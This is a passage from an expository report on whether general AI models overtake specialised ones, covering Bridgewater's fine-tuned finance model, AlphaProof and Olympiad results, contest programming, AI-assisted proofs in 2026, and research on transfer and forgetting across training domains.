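On 1,000 documents, the fine-tuned model would make about 153 mistakes and the best general model about 218. A standard version of the training would have produced a worse model than GPT 5.5, so Bridgewater needed skill in training models as well as good labels. The fine-tuned model cost 13.8 times less to run per task. Neither company has published what the labels or the training cost, so outsiders can't work out how many documents Bridgewater must process before the project pays for itself.

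The companies ran the evaluation themselves, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes, and released results for only some of their tasks. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the result, because it makes its money from Tinker, the fine-tuning service that Bridgewater used (Fortune, 2026). The result is still plausible, because the fine-tuned model learned from examples of the judgements in the test, while the general models had only written instructions.

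### When specialisation pays

Bloomberg and Bridgewater both had financial expertise and private data but used them differently. BloombergGPT learned mainly from text about finance, and a general model can learn much of this from public sources. Bridgewater's labels recorded what its investors wanted to read. Another fund might label the same articles differently, so a model couldn't learn Bridgewater's preferences from public text alone. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* credits these private labels, "not merely public financial text", for the result.

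Knowledge of this kind can keep its value as general models improve. On Bridgewater's tasks, GPT 5.4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT 5.2 but cost 43% more. Bridgewater's advantage comes from the labels rather than Qwen, so fine-tuning a stronger general model on the same labels might give better results, at a higher running cost. Bridgewater can therefore probably keep its advantage by fine-tuning a new foundation model on the labels every year or two.

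OpenEvidence has some of this protection because others don't have its records of what doctors ask, though they can get many of the papers it searches. The protection is probably weaker than Bridgewater's, since a developer of general models could collect similar records from its own medical users, as NYU Langone's questions show.

A company with private information still depends on the developers of general models. Bridgewater could fine-tune Qwen because Alibaba had released the model's weights. If the leading developer didn't release its next model, Bridgewater's document filter could still select what its investors like to read, but it wouldn't benefit from the new model's better reasoning.

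## Mathematics and programming contests: dedicated systems and general models on the same problems

In formal mathematics and contest programming, a computer can mark the answers, whereas Bridgewater's investors had to supply the right answers for training because only they could decide which news articles mattered to them. A computer can check a proof line by line or run a program on test cases, so a developer can train a system on millions of problems without asking an expert about each one. Google DeepMind used this automatic checking to adapt AlphaZero's method from board games to proofs. Its specialised systems came within a point of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and general models scored high enough for gold a year later.

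### How AlphaProof finds a proof

DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). A Lean proof starts with assumptions and a goal. The writer applies commands called tactics, and after each one Lean displays what is left to prove. A small program at Lean's core then checks the finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

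Suppose we assume that P and Q are both true and want to prove that Q and P are both true. One tactic splits the goal into two parts, Q and P. Another proves each part by citing the assumption. Olympiad proofs work the same way, but there are infinitely many possible tactics at each step, and most of them don't lead to a proof.

AlphaProof uses a language model with 3 billion parameters to choose tactics. The model reads the current state of the proof, suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search then tries the most promising ones in Lean, much as AlphaGo Zero's search explored promising moves. Every tactic costs one point, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal, AlphaProof has to prove all the parts, and the score from that point is the score of the worst part:

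$$G(s) = \min_i G(s_i)$$

Here *s* is the state of the proof and the *s*ᵢ are its separate parts. A proof whose parts need 5 and 6 steps scores −6, and one whose parts need 3 and 8 scores −8, although both take 11 steps in total. The rule encourages AlphaProof to divide a hard problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The model first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Next, it learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It then practised by itself, and each success that Lean confirmed made it more likely to suggest similar steps.

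Practice on this scale needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, its general model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced about 80 million statements. A wrong translation did no harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it. This stage used as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips provide in 20 days.

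AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem by practising on variants, such as simpler or more general versions, before returning to the original. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, it solved 33.2% with the equivalent of two minutes on one chip per problem, and 58.3% with the equivalent of 500 days, which is 360,000 times as much computing.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. Experts had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer, such as every function with a certain property, as well as a proof. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly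 disproved most of the wrong ones.

A second specialised system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Its language model proposes extra points and lines for a diagram, and a separate program works out what follows from them. In 2024 it added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles and produced a proof 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system solved 84% of Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 54% for the first version.

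According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the two systems together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Both problems they failed were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

In July 2025 Google entered a version of Gemini with Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Luong and Lockhart (2025) describe the result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI tested an experimental reasoning model on the same problems. Both models read the official questions and wrote proofs in ordinary language.

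| | DeepMind's two systems, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score (out of 42) | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold threshold that year | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Time | Up to three days per problem | Contest time | Contest time |
| Translation by experts | Yes | No | No |

The general models did better, but comparing scores alone overstates their lead. Both only just reached the 2025 gold threshold of 35 points, and DeepMind's specialised systems had come close to gold in 2024. Speed improved much more, and the general models, unlike the specialised systems, didn't need anyone to translate the problems.

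Google disclosed that it gave this version of Gemini further reinforcement learning with more problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a collection of high-quality solutions, and some general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI disclosed less. Alexander Wei, the researcher who announced its result, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing during the test, and denied that the method was specific to the task. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs and three former medallists graded OpenAI's, but neither group checked how the companies had trained their models.

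### Contest programming

OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a more detailed comparison for programming. It covers three OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. The first, o1, was a general model. The second, o1-ioi, was a specialised system that OpenAI made by training o1 further on programming and adding a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming counterpart of the mathematics contest. The third, o3, was a later general model without the hand-designed strategy.

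The informatics Olympiad divides each problem into subtasks and lets contestants submit up to 50 programs per problem. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote test inputs, and OpenAI's software grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on them. This helps because correct programs produce the same outputs, while wrong ones often fail in different ways. The software then ranked the groups and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

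In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, about the same as the median contestant. A gold medal took about 360. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy helped. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. They scored 395.64, enough for gold.

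OpenAI also estimated how the models would rank on CodeForces, a website for programming contests.

| System | CodeForces rating | Share of competitors below it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the sample tests | 2,092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 | 98% |
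| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8% |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. The next general model, o3, was rated another 510 points higher without the strategy, enough to finish ahead of o1-ioi in about 95% of contests. It had learned part of the strategy by itself. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small cases.

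As with BloombergGPT and GPT-4, the resources were unequal, because OpenAI had trained o3 with far more computing power than o1. We also can't tell from the comparison whether a strategy like o1-ioi's would have improved o3 too.

Hand-built strategies remained useful to developers without access to the best models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar method of generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups. With it, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download, became the first open model to reach the gold standard on the 2025 informatics problems. A specialised strategy can evidently make up for part of a gap between general models, though this requires running the weaker model many more times.

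### From contests to open problems

Contest problems have known solutions, and students can solve them in a few hours. In 2026 AI settled several problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades.

| Result | AI system | Type of system | Role of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture disproved (July) | Claude Fable 5 | General | Mathematicians verified the disproof |
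| 3SUM hypothesis refuted (October) | Internal Anthropic model | Unclear | Two computer scientists reworked the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis proved (November) | Claude | General, with an expert guiding it | The whole proof is in Lean |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved (December) | Internal OpenAI model | Unclear | The main result is in Lean |

The Jacobian conjecture is the simplest case to classify because the AI involved was a general model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, disproved the conjecture with Claude Fable 5. That model belongs to the same family as Anthropic's ordinary chatbots.

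Alpöge also worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of this number is off by at most about 1.1 million. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found another result while trying. By October an AI had proved a weaker statement, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the argument. A proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November.

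According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted these months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

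The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers. Its second version was 265 pages long and still left thirteen steps without a proof in ordinary mathematical language.

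Lean only accepts or rejects an argument, so a general model that uses it is still doing the mathematics, whereas a model that uses Stockfish is relying on Stockfish's skill at chess. Lean's checks let the model build on its own work for millions of lines without an early hidden mistake ruining everything after it.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered it to 1.9992. They also refuted a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that she and Alman then simplified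 and strengthened it.

The new 3SUM method has no practical use yet. If the old and new methods took exactly *n*² and *n*^1.9992 steps on a list of *n* numbers, the new one would be twice as fast only when *n* reached 2^1250. The proof matters because many other results depended on the assumption it refuted.

The smooth Poincaré conjecture held that any four-dimensional space that can stretch into the shape of an ordinary sphere can do so without a crease. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can't take that shape without a crease.

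Outsiders can't test the two internal models on other tasks, such as drafting a contract or diagnosing a patient, so they can't tell whether either is a broad model that happens to be excellent at mathematics or one trained mainly for mathematics. The Jacobian and Riemann results are therefore much better evidence than the internal models' results that a general system can do original mathematics.

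### What became of the dedicated provers

Systems built only to write Lean proofs also improved. AlphaProof solved 56.1% of a set of problems from the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Hubert and colleagues recalculated the scores of two open provers on the same set and got 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 1.6% for Kimina-Prover Preview. AlphaProof solved 99.6% of an easier test of school-level problems, and DeepSeek's prover solved 88.9% of a slightly different version, so this test hardly separates the best systems any more.

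Harmonic released its prover Aristotle in October 2025, and the company Axiom launched the same month, according to the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Aristotle wrote Lean proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 mathematical Olympiad, as many as the general models solved. Axiom's prover solved all twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam, though some only after the exam had ended. These results put both systems well ahead of the 2024 version of AlphaProof, but they don't show which of the two is better, because the contests, time and computing power differed.

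Aristotle is also less specialised than its task suggests. It searches for proofs in Lean, as AlphaProof does, but a language model first sketches the argument in ordinary language and breaks it into smaller claims. In January 2026, a general model, GPT-5.2 Pro, supplied the argument for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof.

By August, a general model could do both jobs on a much larger scale. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. The agents finished in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics apart from the statement of the theorem, which was their only line of Lean. The agents had existing proofs to work from, so this is little evidence that they can discover new ones. It does show that dedicated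 systems are no longer the only ones that write Lean at a high level, and the Riemann proof three months later was a far larger example. A dedicated prover may still be cheaper for routine checking, as small models are in other fields.

### Overtaking or absorbing?

These results could mean that general models became clever enough to overtake specialists, or that developers gave general models the specialists' training. Google's gold medal fits the second explanation fairly well. MathArena, which tests models on new contests, gave the 2025 Olympiad problems to models that were publicly available at the time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points, below a bronze medal, while the version that won Google's gold, which had extra mathematical training, scored 35.

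Extra training may not explain the whole gap, because Deep Think also did more work on each problem. Soon after the contest, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly check and revise its proofs, and it solved five of the six problems. The ordinary model therefore already had much of the necessary ability, but it needed a human-designed procedure to use it.

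General models seem to have adopted the specialists' training methods more than their specialised components. Like AlphaProof, they trained on large numbers of problems whose answers a computer could check. But the models that won gold in 2025 used neither the Lean search nor the separate geometry program, and o3 used no hand-written rules for sorting its programs. In 2026 a general model used Lean as a tool, whereas the earlier specialised model had learned everything in it.

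DeepMind's specialised system also depended partly on its general one, even in 2024. AlphaProof could not have trained as it did without Gemini's translations, and it used Gemini again to suggest answers in the contest.

Mathematics therefore gives little support to the idea that general AI will leap ahead while narrow AI stops improving. The specialised systems were about a year ahead of general models, and they kept improving after the general models caught up. If the gains came largely from practice on problems with checkable answers, similar gains should appear first in other fields that allow such practice, unless mathematical training also improves other skills.

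Rival companies have also stayed close. OpenAI and Google announced the same Olympiad score within two days of each other. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one in November. Some of the strongest systems are now internal, though, so competitors can study the published proofs but can't distil the models.

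## Experiments on whether training in one skill improves others

General models became good at mathematics partly by practising on problems that a computer could mark. If that practice also makes a model better at planning or law, its developer can improve it in many fields with one kind of training, and teams that train only on their own speciality may fall behind. If it doesn't, developers need data for each skill, and specialised teams have a good chance of keeping up.

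### How a gain spreads, or fails to

Researchers use the term "transfer" for cases where training on one task improves performance on another. Transfer can happen when a model stores information in a form that several tasks can use, called a shared representation. For example, a model that learns to track variables in a program might use the same internal mechanism to track who owes what in a contract. Transfer can also happen when a model learns a reasoning method that applies to many tasks, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking an answer before giving it.

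Training can also leave other skills unchanged or damage them. A model may forget an old skill because new training changes the parameters that skill depended on. Skills learned together can also interfere with each other. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes this interference to tasks competing for the model's capacity or pulling its parameters in conflicting directions. A model can also overfit by learning quirks of its training problems that are useless elsewhere, such as that every answer is a number.

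### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning to imitate a larger model's solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. They trained another with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its own solutions reached the correct final answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

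| Type of test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.)

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but imitation badly damaged skills that have little to do with mathematics. On a test of following instructions, the score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after imitation and rose slightly to 70.0 after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 models trained by other developers.

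The middle row of the table exaggerates the transfer. Much of the gain comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the untrained model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored above 65. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same untrained model on this test. The 10.7 is therefore probably due more to how the first team ran the test, or how the model formatted its answers, than to an inability to plan. With ACPBench excluded, reinforcement learning raised the average score on other reasoning by 9.5 points and imitation by only 0.9.

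Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in an index:

$$\text{transferability} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

A positive value means that other skills improved too. The index can be misleading when the model has learned little mathematics, because the denominator is then small. A third copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, scored 741.5 for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the copy that used reinforcement learning. Its score was high because it gained little in mathematics and had the same odd ACPBench result, so the raw scores are a better guide.

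A possible reason imitation does more damage is that the copied solutions pull a model towards another model's way of writing, while reinforcement learning mostly makes some of its own answers more likely. In support of this, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities less than imitation did. Their measurements of its internal activity are less convincing. On tasks that need little reasoning, that activity shifted by 36.9 units after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation, a difference far too small to explain the respective scores of 53.2 and 21.1.

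### The same training can have opposite effects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 48,000 of the same mathematics problems to train the Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been trained as an assistant.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
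| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen became better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause forgetting too, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

Some apparent forgetting may be a failure to answer in the required form. After Qwen was trained to imitate solutions, its score on one science test fell from 42.2 to zero, but its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 42.4 to 56.1. It is therefore very unlikely that Qwen forgot all its science. The first test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while GPQA allowed 32,768, so a model that had learned to reason at length may have run out of space on the first test.

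Cheng, Huang and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. They compared 16 of Qwen's attempts at each of 240 questions before training with 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the untrained model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search every time. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in the untrained model's 16 attempts, though it might have appeared in a larger sample.

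They also give a simplified mathematical model of how these preferences spread. With a single training problem *x*, the probability of using strategy *z* on a new problem *x′* becomes:

$$p_{\text{new}}(z \mid x') \propto p_{\text{old}}(z \mid x') \left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(z \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

*c* measures how similarly the model represents the two problems. Suppose the model uses algebra and listing cases equally often on both problems, and training on *x* raises its use of algebra on *x* to 80%. On the new problem, its use of algebra also rises to 80% if *c* is 1, rises to 67% if *c* is 0.5, and stays at 50% if *c* is 0. The increase is transfer if algebra solves the new problem, but forgetting if only listing cases does. The formula assumes that training doesn't change *c*, which is unlikely to be exactly true of a real network.

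Favouring fewer strategies helps most when a model gets only one attempt. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school contest, Qwen solved 16% with one attempt before training and 33% after. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 27 before training and 25 after. On a planning puzzle that it rarely solved before training, training improved results with both one attempt and many, so training doesn't always cause narrowing.

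*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) provides more direct evidence for reusable habits. It tested whether models improved more after training on problems with the same topic as the test problems or on problems with the same method of reasoning. Sharing a method helped more in all 40 comparisons, across five models, even though the same-topic problems looked more like the test. The problems were artificial, but the result suggests that a problem's subject is a poor guide to what will transfer.

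### Some skills need their own data

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on 3,000 problems from one of six fields at a time. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained on other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables only when they were trained on the same kind of problem. The pattern was similar in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

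The three fields that improved easily are common in the text models first learn from. Training in another field may therefore help a model use what it already knows, while an unfamiliar skill has to be learned. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a small Qwen model. Training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised its mathematics score by about 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores each improved mainly from training on that same skill. If practice at puzzles improves mathematics almost as much as practice at mathematics, the model is probably learning something basic, such as how to work through a problem to the end.

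This makes it risky to extrapolate from mathematics to everything else. A model could improve greatly at familiar school subjects without getting any better at following a company's private procedures, which hardly appear in public text.

### Games and code

Language models can also practise by playing games against themselves. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. Its average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although it had not practised on problems like those in the tests. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4. The researchers found that the model had carried over habits from the games, such as working through cases and calculating average winnings.

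Six of the eight tests were mathematical, so the results are evidence of transfer to mathematics more than to reasoning in general. The gain depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, improved by only 2.0 points.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had an AI write 26 new games and trained the same small Qwen model on a larger model's play. The small model's average score on 13 tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5. They also ran a comparison that most studies of this kind lack, training the small model instead on the same amount of ordinary reasoning data from the larger model. That raised its average to 60.8, so about 90% of the gain didn't require games, though self-play afterwards added another 2.4 points.

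*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that students improved at mathematics when a teacher corrected their work on programming or science, and that changing the teacher had a larger effect than changing the subject. The students were probably picking up the teacher's mathematical ability through the other material, so the result can't show that programming itself teaches mathematics.

Training on code is reputed to improve reasoning in general. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. They left out either the mathematics or the pure code (programs without comments or explanations) and replaced it with more of the remaining data. Models trained on pure code were much better at programming than models trained without it, but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics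 tests. Mathematics data raised scores in competitive programming by up to 37.11% but lowered scores for reasoning about code by up to 17.30%.

Because the total amount of text was fixed, these results show the drawbacks of replacing other material with code, not of adding code to an otherwise complete collection. Zhao, Fang and colleagues attribute the benefits found in earlier studies to text that mixes code with explanations, which is plausible because such text contains the reasoning as well as the program.

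### Does specialist training produce a better specialist?

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data, and the medical model did no better on two tests of medical vocabulary. When asked to pick the correct definition of a term from five, the general model got 76.1% right and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be chance. When asked whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon, the general model got 58.8% right and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

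In 367 of the 368 cases where the medical model was wrong about jargon and the general model was right, the medical model had called an ordinary word jargon. It was also too confident. The parts of the network that mattered most for definitions were largely the same in both models, and adjusting how much weight each part received closed the gap. Fine-tuning seems to have made the medical model too likely to classify medical language as specialised, without erasing its knowledge. These results come from one pair of small models, and nobody had trained UltraMedical for either task.

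*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialised one scored 29.0%.

That gap is weak evidence about the effect of scientific training. All four specialised models, including Intern-S1-Pro, belong to one family, while the general models include the most expensive in the world. The models also differ in size, pretraining data and how long they reason before answering. A fair test would give one copy of a model scientific training and another copy the same amount of general training, then compare both with the original.

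*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) comes closer by comparing general and specialised models with the same architecture. The specialised models usually did no better than the general ones in their own subjects. Together with the jargon study, this suggests that specialist training often adds little, even when the models are the same size. Bridgewater's model is an exception, because its training included the kind of judgement the test required.

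### When a generalist loses nothing

A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026), about which situations a model can tell apart, gives conditions under which breadth doesn't hurt performance. For example, if two drugs have the same price, a billing model can treat them as identical without error, but a medical model can't. A general model that distinguishes them will be just as good at billing and can also do the medical task.

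Let Δ be a model's excess loss on a task, meaning the extra prediction error caused by treating different situations as the same. It can't be negative. For an equal mixture of *T* tasks, the excess loss is the average:

$$\Delta_{\text{mixture}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

If the average is zero, every term is zero, so the generalist matches the best possible specialist on every task. A specialist that merges situations will do worse on another task that requires telling them apart.

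The theorem assumes that the generalist has reached zero excess loss on the whole mixture, that its way of distinguishing situations stays fixed, and that it makes perfect use of those distinctions. It doesn't show that training will produce such a model, or what resources that would take. Getting close to zero isn't enough either, because if the average excess loss over 100 tasks is 0.01, the excess on one of them could be as high as 1.

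When capacity is limited, a generalist can represent a specialist's features less accurately than the specialist does. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (Stiles and Wornell, 2026) considers how many bits a model can keep about each thing it observes. In the paper's mathematical model, using *r* bits on a feature reduces the uncertainty about it to 2^(−2*r*) of its original value. Suppose there are 16 features and a specialist keeps only four of them. With four bits in total, the specialist reduces the uncertainty in its four features to 25%, while a generalist that spreads the bits evenly reduces it only to 71% in all 16. With 64 bits, the generalist reduces the uncertainty in every feature to less than 0.5%, while the specialist's uncertainty about the other 12 is unchanged.

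Stiles and Wornell prove that when tasks depend mainly on the specialist's features but also need something it leaves out, the specialist does better than the generalist with a small enough budget and worse with a large enough one. The specialist has no such disadvantage on a task that needs only its features.

Experiments with real models fit this fairly well. *MoEMB* (2026) compared general and specialised versions of models that turn images and text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. The general version trailed by 3.0 points with 2 billion parameters, 1.9 with 9 billion and 1.1 with 35 billion, of which it used about 3 billion at a time. The training signals from different tasks hardly conflicted, so limited capacity was the more likely cause of the gap. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), robot controllers specialised by task succeeded 40.6% of the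 time, against 27.2% for one shared model, so interference between tasks can still be large. But if capacity is the main problem, larger models should keep narrowing the gap.

### Offering every tool at once

A model can have a skill and still not recognise when to use it. Most tests of agents provide only the tools the task needs, such as a web browser for a search problem. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduced General AgentBench to remove that help. Ten agents attempted 496 tasks in search, programming, reasoning and tool use, first with only the tools for each field and then with all the tools.

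Most agents' average scores fell by 10% to 30%. GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.3 to 24.0 on a test of mathematical reasoning over long documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7.0% overall and improved at search, from 16.2 to 23.1 on one test. Agents that improved at search often did so by using tools meant for other fields. In one case, an agent looking for a particular AI model queried a catalogue of models directly, whereas an agent limited to web search found only a superficial description.

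These results don't contradict Dalla Riva's theorem, which assumes that a model makes perfect use of what it can distinguish. The agents had the same parameters in both settings, so they hadn't lost any abilities, but they had more to read and more ways to go wrong in the general setting. A company can avoid much of the loss by giving a general model a short list of tools, turning a general system into a narrow product without any training. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the small loss for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that newer ones may lose less performance.

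### Do abilities rise together?

AI developers train their models on many subjects at once, so the models can improve in all of them even if training in one subject does little for the others. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models that score high on one benchmark usually score high on others, even in different fields. One general factor accounted for much of the difference between models. A second, smaller factor distinguished models that were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

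Comparing old models with new ones strengthens the correlations between test scores, because the newer models have had more computing power and better data for almost everything. Among models released at around the same time, the correlations can be much weaker. In the scores that Li, Ming and colleagues published for agents given only the relevant tools, the correlation is about 0.6 between two programming tests, SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, but about −0.2 between SWE-Bench and a test of mathematics in long documents. Both figures are rough because there were only ten agents, but being the best at programming didn't guarantee being good at the mathematics test.

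In July 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared AI time horizons across fields. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. The leading models had horizons of roughly one to three hours in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

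A model's abilities in two fields can grow at the same rate while one remains far behind the other. If its horizons in both fields double every four months and one is 64 times shorter, the shorter one is six doublings, or two years, behind. A general model could therefore overtake specialised software in one field well before it is useful in another.

This unevenness matters more for whole jobs, because they usually need several skills. An agent that writes excellent code but often presses the wrong button can't run an office's accounts on its own. Its developer could train it to use the screen, or connect it to specialised software that avoids the screen. Until then, its programming ability will make it look closer to replacing an accountant than it is.

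## Proteins and robots: domains whose data are not text

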